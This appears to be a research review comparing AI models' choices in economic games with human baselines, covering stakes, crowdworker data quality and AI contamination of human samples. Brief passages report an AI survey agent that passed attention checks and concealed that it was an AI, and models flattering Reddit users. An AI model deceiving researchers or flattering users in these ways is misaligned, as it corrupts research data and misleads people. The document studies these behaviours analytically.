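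These contestants are an unusual sample because they applied to appear on television and the producers selected them. They also made their choices in front of a national audience, which may have included their friends and employers, so some may have cooperated to protect their reputations. Others may have felt freer to steal because it was part of a game. The show is better evidence of how people behave in public than of how they would divide the same money in private.

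Online poker provides data on large sums without a studio audience. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe a study by Goldreich and Pomorski (2011) of 1,246 tournaments with an average prize pool of around $80,000. Once nine or fewer players remained, they could negotiate how to divide the prize money instead of playing on. The size of the pool had only a small effect on whether players proposed a deal or reached one, and no significant effect in tournaments with less than $100,000 at stake. Poker players are used to risking money, though, so they may react less to a large prize than other people would.

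Larger stakes also had a limited effect in a trust game, in which one person sends money to another, who can then return some of it. *Does stake size matter in trust games* (Johansson-Stenman, Mahmud and Martinsson, 2005) reports an experiment with this game in rural Bangladesh. People sent a smaller share as the stakes rose, but most still sent a substantial part when the stakes were very large.

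### Why the studies disagree

Karagözoğlu and Urhan concluded that experiments on bargaining and sharing do not clearly show how larger sums affect behaviour. One reason is that many of the experiments were too small to detect an effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.145 standard deviations, a study would need about 750 people at each of two stake levels. The largest study in Larney and colleagues' analysis had 397 people in total. Carpenter and colleagues (2005) reported no significant effect of raising the sum from $10 to $100, but they had only about 40 people in each game. Their estimated effects were 0.33 standard deviations for dictator gifts and 0.36 for ultimatum offers, both larger than the average effect.

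Two studies can also find nearly the same effect when only one of the results is statistically significant. Tompkinson and Bethwaite (1995) asked 43 lawyers about hypothetical ultimatum games for $10 and $10,000. The average offer fell from 43% to 36%, and the average smallest acceptable offer from 36% to 26%. Over the same range, the Czech students' average offer fell from 43% to 37%, and their average smallest acceptable offer from 38% to 30%. The studies differ mainly in their number of participants, although Novakova and Flegr contrast their own significant result with the lawyers' non-significant one.

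Many early experiments also varied the stakes too little. Forsythe and colleagues (1994) compared $5 with $10, a difference that might not matter. The disagreement between some studies with very large stakes is less obvious to explain. In Cameron's experiment in Indonesia, the largest sum was worth about three months' wages, and proposers did not lower their offers. The Indian proposers lowered theirs, but they had just read instructions that encouraged them to offer as little as possible. Those instructions may have had more influence when there was more money to keep.

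Differences in wealth make the sums harder to compare. Thaler expected richer people to insist on larger offers because they can better afford to reject small ones. If so, dividing $400 should lead to fewer rejections in a poor village than in a rich city. Andersen and colleagues gave some participants a chance to earn money before the game, but this had no clear effect on offers. The earnings averaged only 493 rupees, about a week's wages, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of lasting differences in wealth.

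Experience can also change how stakes affect offers. In Slovakia, each person played ten rounds with different partners. First-round offers were similar at all stakes, but over time they fell only in the high-stakes games. Proposers seem to have learned that people rarely reject large amounts of money. Single-round experiments can't show this learning, so they may be a poor guide to how experienced negotiators behave.

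### Which figures to use as a high-stakes baseline

The usual average of 28%, perhaps reduced by a few points, is a reasonable baseline for dictator gifts when the sum is below about $100. Larney and colleagues' line suggests a gift about 9 points lower for $1,000 than for $10, if the standard deviation is 20 points. The Czech students' hypothetical gifts fell by about 4 points over that range. Human dictators with $1,000 would therefore probably give roughly 19% to 24%, so a model that gives 22% should count as similar to people. There are too few paid experiments to support any particular figure for sums worth several months' income.

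Ultimatum offers usually average about 40%, and this figure does not clearly need correcting for sums up to about $100. Cameron's results suggest that it may also hold for much larger sums. The Indian average of 19% is a suitable baseline only for proposers who read the same instructions, such as the AI models that Polachek and colleagues tested.

Rejections need a separate baseline for large sums. The Indian data are the best available because the money was real and many offers were low. They suggest a rejection rate of 20% to 30% for low offers when the sum being divided is a month's income, and close to zero for similar offers when it is a year's income. The Czech students' answers are a poor substitute because they probably exaggerate how much money people would give up to punish an unfair offer. An AI model that rejects 20% of a year's income in a prompt may look normal beside those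 students, but hardly anyone in the Indian villages turned down such an offer when the money was real.

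## Crowdworkers and students as the human sample

Few researchers can afford to offer stakes worth a month's wages, so most human baselines come from students or crowdworkers. Crowdworkers complete tasks and studies on online platforms for small sums. Two common platforms are Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a general marketplace for short tasks, and Prolific, which recruits people for research.

### How researchers build an online baseline

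Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, followed a typical procedure for a survey about drones and privacy. They admitted US adults with an approval rate (the share of past work that clients accepted) above 98%. They paid a flat fee of $1.25 for five minutes and included two attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them can easily answer. Researchers who run a game usually add a quiz on the rules. If the choices are incentivised, they also pay a bonus that depends on the outcome.

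Recruitment, payment and screening can each change the baseline even if the sum in the game stays the same. Filtering by approval rate favours people who have done many studies and know what researchers accept. A flat fee rewards speed, since someone who rushes through a five-minute survey in half the time earns $30 an hour instead of $15, whatever they answer. A bonus makes the choice matter only if people expect to receive it. A comprehension quiz removes people who misunderstood the game, but it also makes everyone else think about the payoffs just before they choose.

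Excluding careless participants matters because their answers can shift the average. Suppose that attentive participants in a dictator game give away 28% on average, but 10% of all participants pick a random figure between 0% and 100%, which averages 50%. The baseline becomes 0.9 × 28 + 0.1 × 50 = 30.2%. Excluding the careless participants corrects the average but leaves a sample that may be more conscientious than the public.

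Students are easy to recruit, but they are young and mostly well educated. *The Effect of $1, $5 and $10 Stakes*, a study of an online dictator game, repeats the common criticism that Western undergraduates are unlikely to represent people in general. Students may also know the person running the experiment or expect to meet the other players, so they have more reason than anonymous crowdworkers to look generous. Mei and colleagues' classroom players were also mostly unpaid.

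### Four games with and without a dollar at stake

In *Economic Games on the Internet*, Amir, Rand and Gal (2012) tested whether the tiny bonuses common on MTurk affect behaviour. They randomly assigned 756 people to one of four games, with or without stakes. Everyone received $0.40 and had to answer every question about the rules correctly. Those playing for stakes could earn up to $1 more, while the others saw their scores but earned nothing extra.

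The games were the dictator game, the ultimatum game, a trust game and a public goods game. In the trust game, the researchers tripled whatever the first player sent. In the public goods game, four players each had 40 units and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. For each unit contributed, a player got back half a unit, while the group as a whole received two.

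| Choice | No stakes | Up to $1 | Earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator gift | 43.8% | 33.2% | 28.4% |
| Ultimatum offer | 46.1% | 49.7% | 35.4% to 48.4% |
| Smallest acceptable ultimatum offer | 33.7% (both groups) | No significant difference | 19.2% to 36.0% |
| Amount sent in the trust game | 56.6% (both groups) | No significant difference | 50.9% |
| Share returned in the trust game | 40.1% (both groups) | No significant difference | 36.5% |
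| Public goods contribution | 67.7% (both groups) | No significant difference | 40% to 70.4% |

In the dictator game, people gave away an average of 43.8% when no money was at stake and 33.2% when the stake was one dollar. An AI model that gives 40% would therefore look less generous than the unpaid people and more generous than the paid ones. Carelessness among the unpaid people can't explain much of the difference between the two groups. If they had the same preferences as the paid people but some chose at random, about 63% of them would have had to do so to raise the average that much.

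Stakes mattered much less in the other games. Ultimatum offers rose only slightly, and the rise was only borderline significant. But each version of each game had only about 95 people, so the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. The results for these games rule out a shift as large as many people might expect, but not one of a few percentage points.

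The ultimatum results also show how an exclusion can change a finding. Responders stated in advance which offers they would accept, and some were inconsistent, accepting a low offer but rejecting a higher one. This was more common when no money was at stake. When Amir and colleagues excluded the inconsistent responders, stakes had no significant effect on the smallest offer people would accept, but when they included them, stakes reduced rejection rates for some offers. A researcher comparing a model with these responders could therefore find a different gap depending on how they treat inconsistent answers.

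### The case for online samples

The averages in these online games were close to those from laboratories, where the stakes are often around ten times higher. Other researchers have found the same. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* cites an average gift of 26.7% in an online dictator game, against 28.3% in Engel's meta-analysis. It also cites a comparison using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. People playing online cooperated about as often as people in a laboratory with stakes ten times as high.

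Online and laboratory studies usually recruit different people, so similar averages could hide differences that cancel out. Hergueux and Jacquemet (2012), in *Social preferences in the online laboratory*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning people from one pool to play online or in a university laboratory, with the same payments and screens. They concluded that online behaviour was reliable.

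Crowdworkers may pay more attention than students. *Instrumenting Beliefs in Threshold Public Goods* cites research by Berinsky and colleagues in which MTurk participants were more attentive than undergraduates. A carefully run online game with a small bonus is therefore a reasonable baseline for how people divide ten dollars, and for dictator gifts it is much better than an unpaid game. It leaves open how people would divide large sums, and these studies were run before participants could ask a chatbot to answer for them.

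### Attention, experience and disbelief

Much of the bad data in online studies comes from people rather than bots. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Litman found a global industry of people who take surveys for money, some of whom trade MTurk worker IDs on Facebook. Many answers that look automated come from people abroad who speak little or no English. Someone who can't read the instructions will answer the same way whether the prompt mentions $10 or $10,000, so these people make a sample look less sensitive to stated stakes than it is.

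Data quality depends heavily on the choice of platform. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Platforms that manage their own participants gave better data on nearly every measure than marketplaces that combine several sources, and they cost less per usable answer despite their higher prices. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that two of the researchers work for Prolific, one of the platforms that manage their own participants. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing bad respondents afterwards generally helps, but found no single reliable way to do it. Choosing a good platform is therefore probably more effective than cleaning data from a poor one.

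Even honest and attentive crowdworkers may have taken part in a great many studies. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the Prolific records of 408 people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They had made 712,930 submissions in just over three years, or about 1,750 each. Some of them have probably played a dictator game many times. The Slovak ultimatum experiment, in which proposers lowered their offers over ten high-stakes rounds, suggests that practice can change behaviour. Experienced crowdworkers may therefore be a good baseline for people who bargain often but a poor one for people facing an unfamiliar choice.

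Online participants must also trust that another person will receive the money. A dictator who doubts this has less reason to give, and a responder who thinks the offer came from a computer has nobody to punish. *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey et al., 2003) found that people rejected low offers from a person more often than low offers from a computer. Doubt would therefore make human dictators look less generous and human responders more tolerant of low offers. Experimental economists, unlike many psychologists, have a strong rule against deceiving participants, partly to prevent such suspicion.

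### How AI answers enter human data

Some participants now get answers from an AI model, which is an unusual problem for a comparison between people and AI because it mixes the two sides. Suppose that people average H and a model averages A, but the same model wrote a share c of the supposedly human answers. The recorded human average is then:

recorded average = (1 − c) × H + c × A

and the measured gap is:

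A − recorded average = (1 − c) × (A − H)

If AI wrote 10% of the participants' answers and behaves like the model in the study, the measured gap between people and the model shrinks by 10% but keeps its sign. If the participants used a different AI, the sign can change. For example, if people give 28% and 10% of the answers come from an AI that gives 50%, the recorded average is 30.2%. A model that gives 29% would then look less generous than people, although it is slightly more generous.

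Early estimates of AI use by crowdworkers were high. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that AI had helped to write between 33% and 46% of MTurk workers' summaries of medical abstracts, but the sample was only 46 summaries. In July 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about a third of summaries on Prolific were AI-written. In a follow-up with 720 people, asking them not to use AI and showing the abstract as an image reduced the estimate from 28% to 16%. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so these rates are not a good guide to AI use in experiments in which people divide money.

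Later estimates of AI use vary widely between platforms and tasks. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded keystrokes in three Prolific studies from mid-2025. About 9% of participants submitted text they could not have typed themselves, which suggests they used AI or some other outside help. In Xu and Malkin's drone survey, run at about the same time, fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific appeared to use AI for written answers, compared with more than 80% on MTurk.

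Sehgal and colleagues had more direct evidence, because their 408 participants also donated their ChatGPT histories. Although 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, they had used it for only 1% of submissions. The 5% of participants who used it most accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The 1% estimate leaves out other chatbots, which most participants also used. It is still the best available figure for a typical Prolific study, since it covers more than 127,000 studies of many kinds, while the higher estimates come from a few studies that asked for written answers.

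The table applies some of these rates to an invented case in which people give 28% and the AI gives 50%, so the true gap is 22 percentage points.

| Share of AI answers | Source of the rate | Recorded human average | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All Prolific submissions (Sehgal and colleagues) | 28.2% | 21.8 |
| 9% | Participants in three Prolific studies (Asher and colleagues) | 30.0% | 20.0 |
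| 33% | Summaries on Prolific in 2023 (Veselovsky and colleagues) | 35.3% | 14.7 |
| 80% | Written answers on MTurk (Xu and Malkin) | 45.6% | 4.4 |

Contamination of 1% is trivial beside the 10-point effect of adding a dollar, but at 80% the researcher is mostly comparing AI with AI. Multiple-choice questions offer limited protection, since about half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers. More than half involved attitudes, preferences or other personal judgements, for which only the participant's own view is useful.

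AI help can distort both the average and the spread of human results. In Asher and colleagues' studies, people with suspicious answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so contamination can make human skill look higher than it is. In the 2023 Prolific study, the AI-written summaries were much more alike than the human-written ones. Lin (2026) warns in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that AI help can also make extreme attitudes look rarer. This matters for a baseline of aggression, where a few extreme people may be an important part of the result.

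### AI agents that take surveys alone

An AI agent can complete a whole study without a person. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one built from OpenAI's o4-mini model. The agent had an invented age, income and education, remembered its earlier answers, and typed one key at a time with occasional mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It also avoided revealing itself as an AI by declining 97.7% of tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution.

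The agent was less convincing on a scale that measures a person's desire for social chaos. It averaged 1.14 out of a possible 1 to 7 and never agreed with two of the statements, which Westwood attributes partly to the model's safety training. Agents like this in a human sample would make people look more peaceful than they are, so an AI model that really was more peaceful than people would look ordinary.

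Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a survey is much easier than staying on a platform, where an agent needs a verified account and a believable history. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Gordon and colleagues' study supports the objection. They detected agents in 11% to 16% of MTurk responses and at most 1% elsewhere, and the detected agents looked more like older bots than language models.

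Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026) found less reassuring rates in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. Between 6% and 41% of online participants failed their tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people they tested in person. Some of those who failed online may be careless people or people with poor English rather than AI agents. Even so, both studies found large differences between platforms, so a single contamination rate for online research would be misleading.

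Agents are becoming cheaper to use. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine agents, three of which ran on a home computer for little more than the price of electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine. Their written answers differed from human ones much more than their ratings or response times did, so a baseline of only numerical choices lacks the most useful evidence for detecting them. These agents ran on small or older models, and those using newer ones may be harder to detect.

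Prolific offers researchers double their costs for any submission that its own checks identify as an AI agent (*What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*). The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that passes the checks, or a real person who copies a chatbot's answer. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions to studies that had explicitly banned AI and in which the researchers had decided whether to pay. The researchers had approved all 60.

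### Reddit verdicts as the human standard

Some researchers recruit no one and use found data, which people produced for their own reasons. Studies of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily, have used the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. People there describe a conflict in their lives, and strangers judge who was in the wrong. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models' responses with these judgements. The models approved of the writer's behaviour in 42% of the cases in which the forum had condemned it.

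Found data have the advantage that the conflicts matter to the people who describe them, and the commenters have no experimenter to please and no fee to earn by rushing. But the forum's official verdict follows the most popular comment, so if 70% of readers condemn the writer and 30% don't, it will normally record only the condemnation. Researchers who select posts with a negative verdict therefore set the human approval rate to zero. If individual readers approved 30% of the time, a model that approves 42% of the time would be 12 points more approving than a typical reader, rather than 42.

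The commenters also risk nothing. They don't know the writer, hear only one side and will never see what happens if the writer takes their advice. A friend may soften criticism or keep quiet for fear of losing the friendship. A friend may also be stricter than a stranger, for instance if they live with the writer and will have to face the next argument. Professional advisers often meet the client again after the advice has succeeded or failed.

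The forum's verdicts are therefore a reasonable standard for whether a model approves of behaviour that most detached observers condemn. This matters because people may turn to a chatbot for an outsider's opinion. To find out whether a model flatters people more than their friends do, researchers would need to record what friends say in person to someone involved in a real conflict. If friends approved in 40% of the same cases, the models would hardly differ from them, though both would be far more forgiving than Reddit.

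## Whether AI models are more generous than people

The claim that AI models are more generous than people comes in large part from *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study in which ChatGPT-4 gave away half of $100 while people gave about $26. Wadley's announcement for the University of Michigan called ChatGPT "more altruistic and cooperative than average humans". The study tested versions of ChatGPT from March 2023, so its results for the models are now mostly of historical interest. Later experiments used newer models, larger sums and different opponents, and some of the models gave away almost nothing.

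### ChatGPT and the classroom players

Mei and colleagues took their human data from MobLab Classroom, a platform for running economic experiments in class. The 88,595 players came from 59 countries and used the platform between 2015 and 2023. Mei and colleagues do not mention payment when they describe these students, and most of them were not paid. ChatGPT played for fictitious payoffs, usually in 30 separate sessions for each role.

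The table gives some of the results. ChatGPT-3 is the paper's name for GPT-3.5. In the trust game, the first player has sent $50, which triples to $150, and the second player decides how much to return.

| Choice | People | ChatGPT-3 | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator gift out of $100 | $26 | $35 | $50 |
| Amount returned out of $150 in the trust game | $59 | $113 | $89 |
| Cooperation in the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma | 45% | 77% | 92% |

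Real money would probably not have closed these gaps. Dictators in paid experiments give about as much as the students did. The *Golden Balls* contestants cooperated slightly more than half the time, which is much closer to the students' rate than to ChatGPT-4's, although they played only once and on television.

Mei and colleagues also estimated how much weight each player puts on their own payoff. One of their formulas for a player's satisfaction is:

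U = (b × √own payoff + (1 − b) × √partner's payoff)²

The weight b is 1 for someone who cares only about themselves. A dictator gets the highest U by dividing the money so that:

own payoff ÷ partner's payoff = (b ÷ (1 − b))²

An equal split implies b = 0.5, and giving away 26% implies b = 0.63. If people gave only 20%, which is plausible for $1,000, b would rise to 0.67. Raising the stakes would therefore make people look slightly more selfish and ChatGPT-4 look more generous by comparison.

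As a responder in the ultimatum game, ChatGPT-4 most often set its minimum at $1 out of $100, an offer that fewer than a fifth of the students would have accepted. This is weak evidence of generosity, since a responder earns more by accepting $1 than by rejecting it. The comparison also depends heavily on the stakes, because ChatGPT-4's tolerance of low offers looks much less unusual beside the Indian villagers who were dividing a year's income than beside students who had no money at stake.

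Small changes to the prompt affected ChatGPT's choices. ChatGPT-3 gave more as dictator when the prompt asked for an explanation or mentioned a host handing over the money. ChatGPT-4 usually accepted $1 when told to act as a mathematician, but usually demanded $50 when told to act as a legislator. As the possible investment in the trust game grew, ChatGPT-4 went from returning two-thirds of the tripled money to returning half, while ChatGPT-3 became more generous.

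*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared four later models with the same classroom players. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 gave more than people in the dictator game, but only Qwen2.5 offered more than people in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-V3 also contributed more than people to a public good, while Qwen2.5 contributed less, so a model can be more generous than people in one game and less generous in another. The models' choices changed significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and role when they had to pick from 21 options instead of naming any amount.

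Many other comparisons have weaker human data. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, lists 15 studies and concludes that models are generally fairer or more cooperative than people, or make choices closer to those game theory recommends. Most of the studies took their human figures from earlier publications, and two had no human players at all. The studies also disagree. Teo summarises one of them, by Mozikov and colleagues (2024), as finding GPT-4 "hyper-rational", although Mei and colleagues had found it unusually altruistic.

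### Ten models in the villagers' game

The most direct high-stakes test is by Polachek and colleagues, who gave ten models the instructions from the ultimatum experiment in Northeast India. They told each model to respond as if it were human and promised it payment in cash. The sum at stake was 20, 200, 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 rupees. No villager had played for the largest sum. At the paper's exchange rate, 20,000 rupees is now worth about $239. The researchers also told the model that it already had either nothing or 493 rupees, the average that some villagers had earned before the game. They ran each combination 150 times.

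The prompt kept the villagers' advice that a proposer should offer the minimum to a responder who only wants money. Polachek and colleagues adapted the same text for a dictator game, again advising the player to give as little as possible. No villagers played that dictator game, so it has no matching human baseline.

The table gives average ultimatum offers for the four sums the villagers faced. The last column shows each model's average dictator gift across the same sums.

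| Player | 20 rupees | 200 rupees | 2,000 rupees | 20,000 rupees | Dictator gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 24% | 17% | 14% | 12% | No data |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 44% | 43% | 42% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 35% | 37% | 37% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 40% | 40% | 30% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 36% | 37% | 28% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9% | 39% | 39% | 28% | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 17% | 18% | 32% | 25% | 49% |
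| Claude Opus 4.1 | 23% | 37% | 8% | 14% | 4% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 5% | 1% | 19% | 1% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6% | 3% | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

The model names used here come from the paper's text. The appendix lists the technical names of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 for the models named in the text as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, so it is unclear which versions the researchers tested.

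GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o offered more than the villagers at every sum. Their lead was four to five percentage points larger at 20,000 rupees than at 20, so higher stakes did not weaken the claim that these models are more generous than people. However, only 24 villagers made offers at the highest sum, so the increase could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered less than the villagers at every sum, and the other four models offered more at some sums and less at others. Compared with the usual human average of 40%, only GPT-5.1 would look more generous than people.

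Polachek and colleagues fitted a line in which the villagers' offer falls by 0.020 for each unit of the natural logarithm of the sum. The effect of multiplying the sum by ten is then:

0.020 × ln 10 = 0.020 × 2.30 = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points

The most responsive models' offers fell by about half as much. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a smaller share at every step. GPT-5.1 did so for the four sums that the villagers faced, but its offer rose again to 48% at 200,000 rupees. Several other models' offers rose and fell as the sum grew. Claude Opus 4.1's offer, for example, rose from 23% to 37% and then fell to 8%. A study would find it much more generous than people at 200 rupees but less generous at 2,000 rupees.

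People offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, but only five of the ten models generally did so: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4 gave away 49% as dictator but offered only 23% on average when the other player could reject the offer. Polachek and colleagues conclude that half the models did not understand the strategic difference between the games. The wording may also have contributed, because the ultimatum instructions include a longer argument for a minimal offer. A model that follows advice closely might therefore offer less in that game even if it understands the risk of rejection.

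Polachek and colleagues also tested an ultimatum prompt that repeated the instruction to respond as if human. The repetition raised offers by an estimated 30 percentage points for Kimi K1.5, 21 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 15 for GPT-4, but lowered them by 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By comparison, a thousandfold increase in the stakes lowered the villagers' offers by 12 points. The repetition also nearly removed the effect of the stakes on Claude Opus 4.1's offers. For each tenfold increase in the stakes, its fitted offers fell by 4.4 points under the original prompt, almost exactly as the villagers' did, but by only 0.5 points when the instruction was repeated.

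GPT-4 and Kimi K1.5 each lowered their offers by about 15 points when the prompt said they already had 493 rupees, while real earnings had no clear effect on the villagers' offers.

### Larger sums and other opponents

Araujo and Uhlig used much simpler prompts, with no advice to make low offers. They asked six models, most of them small enough to run on a laptop, how to divide $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 in an ultimatum game. The model either decided for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or another AI. No people took part, so the only human comparison is with the usual human average from earlier experiments.

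The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Average offer | Change when the sum is ten times larger | Change when the model advises a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | No clear change | −10 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23% | +6 | No clear change |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (32B) | 33% | −5 | −13 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44% | −9 | −72 |
| Mistral (7B) | 62% | −5 | No clear change |
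| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 68% | −13 | −5 |

As the sum grew, four of the six models offered a smaller share and Gemma 3 offered a larger one. In most paid experiments, people's ultimatum offers barely change with the sum, so the four models responded more strongly to imaginary money than people do to real money. A human baseline for $10 would overstate the generosity of some models at $10,000 and understate that of another.

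Offers often depended more on who was playing than on the sum. Llama 3.3 offered another AI about 92% of $10 when it decided for itself, but about 20% when it advised a person. According to the fitted results, when DeepSeek-R1-Distill played for itself, it offered a person half of any sum, but its offer to another AI fell as the sum rose, from 54% of $10 to 6% of $10,000.

The difference between deciding and advising matters because a company or user who asks a model to negotiate is usually risking their own money. If a researcher tested Llama 3.3 as a player with its own money and a company then used it as an adviser, the model's shift, A_T − A_D, would be about 72 points, compared with about 11 for human dictators online when a real dollar was at stake. Better human data would correct only a small part of such an error.

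Offers above 50% may also reflect poor judgement about what the other player will accept. In one case, Mistral advised keeping $1 and offering $9 to make acceptance more likely. People rarely reject an equal split, so offering $9 instead of $5 raises the chance of acceptance very little. Someone who sees only the offer could easily mistake this misjudgement for exceptional kindness.

### What a stated payment can mean to a model

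A stated sum can influence a model even if the model has no use for money. Language models learn from human writing, including stories about large sums and reports of these experiments, so changing the sum in a prompt can make a different answer more likely. The model may also be following an instruction to imitate someone who expects payment.

Polachek and colleagues published two examples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering. Both mention that proposers in real experiments typically offer 30% to 40% and that people often reject offers below 20%. One also raises the possibility that the experiment was testing whether participants follow the advice, and calls the scenario hypothetical even though the prompt had promised cash. Both end with an offer of 5 rupees out of 20. Because the reasoning mixes knowledge about people with guesses about what the user wants, the offer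 is hard to interpret as a preference about money.

Some models have refused payment. Wang and colleagues quote a response from a study of patience by Goli and Singh (2024), in which a model said it could not "accept tokens as payment". Tokens would have been a doubtful incentive anyway, because in a typical experiment each session ends with the model's answer, before it can use what it has earned.

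Researchers can still test whether the mention of payment matters. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues had models divide 100 points 25 times, at different exchange rates, either between two investments or between themselves and another person. They then removed the payment rule or multiplied the stakes by 10, 100 or 1,000, and scored how consistent the choices were. A score of 1 means that all the choices fit a single stable set of preferences.

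Removing the payment rule made almost no difference, even though in the investment task the same edit also replaced an instruction to maximise the payoff with one to choose whatever the model liked most. The largest reported change was a fall of 0.004 in GPT-4o's score.

Multiplying the stakes had a large effect only on Qwen2.5, whose consistency score for investments fell from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and finally 0.802. Averages in comparable human experiments range from 0.881 to 0.980. A player with stable preferences could choose differently at larger stakes and still be perfectly consistent, so the fall looks more like difficulty with large numbers than greed or caution. The score can't measure generosity, because a model that always keeps everything and one that always gives everything away are both consistent.

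In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested whether promising AI models money improves their performance. They gave 23 models eight tasks with right answers, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a grid. Some prompts offered $0.50 per correct answer and others said there was no payment. Half of each kind also told the model it was a human participant. Average accuracy was between 68.1% and 68.6% under every prompt, including a neutral one.

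Belotti and colleagues explain that a model cannot withhold effort, because each question sets off a fixed computation. This applies less well to models that can vary how long they reason before answering. The researchers set the reasoning effort of those models to high, which left less room for a promise of money to increase it.

The lack of an effect on accuracy is weak evidence about generosity, because generosity does not depend on effort. The models in the two ultimatum studies often changed their offers when the stated sum changed, even though nobody paid them. Researchers should therefore give a model the same stated stakes as the people in the baseline, but they can't assume the model will respond to those stakes the way people respond to real ones.

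A planned study may provide a closer human comparison for Wang and colleagues' tasks. Gai (2026), a registration also titled *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, describes experiments on Prolific with a representative US sample. They cover both consistency and choices in games, and data collection is due to run from late July to mid-September 2026.

### Reasoning and cooperation

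Step-by-step reasoning can make a model less cooperative. In a public goods game, a model that works out its own payoff will find that contributing loses money, and in an ultimatum game, the same calculation leads to a minimal offer. Kitadai and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Teo, found that models with greater reasoning ability played the ultimatum game more like the theoretical solution and less like people.

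DeepSeek-R1's results fit this pattern. It gave almost nothing as dictator in Polachek and colleagues' experiment, and its most common ultimatum offer was a single rupee. But the experiment did not compare the same model with and without reasoning, so other differences in training could explain the result. The instructions also included the argument for a minimal offer, and a model that reasons carefully about its instructions may be more likely to follow that argument. With Araujo and Uhlig's simpler prompts, a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 offered people about half.

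More capable models are not always less generous. GPT-5.1 made the highest average offers of the ten models in the villagers' game. It also gave away 31% as dictator, where the recipient could not reject the offer. In Mei and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-3 became more generous when asked to explain its choice. This may be because justifying a choice to someone draws attention to fairness, while reasoning about the best move draws attention to the payoffs.

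Teo proposes a broader theory that models reproduce the textbook solutions of familiar games, while people depart from them because their ability to calculate is limited. In the dictator game, the textbook solution is to give nothing. DeepSeek-R1 did this, but GPT-4 gave away almost half even after reading that it should give as little as possible. The theory may describe some reasoning models, but it doesn't explain generous models like GPT-4.

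Developers can also change these tendencies through training. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o cooperated too readily and responded too little to incentives. They trained one version on examples of self-interested choices and another on choices that follow a moral rule, in which a player considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. A small set of artificial examples was enough to produce lasting differences between the two versions. Generosity in a game is therefore a property of a particular version of a model, and further training may remove it.

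### What a high-stakes baseline changes

The clearest evidence on whether AI models are more generous than people comes from dictator games. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 gave away between 47% and 50% of the largest sum in Polachek and colleagues' experiment, now worth about $2,400. People would probably give away 19% to 24% of $1,000, and there is little reason to expect them to give a larger share of $2,400. These four models therefore look more generous than people by more than 20 percentage points.

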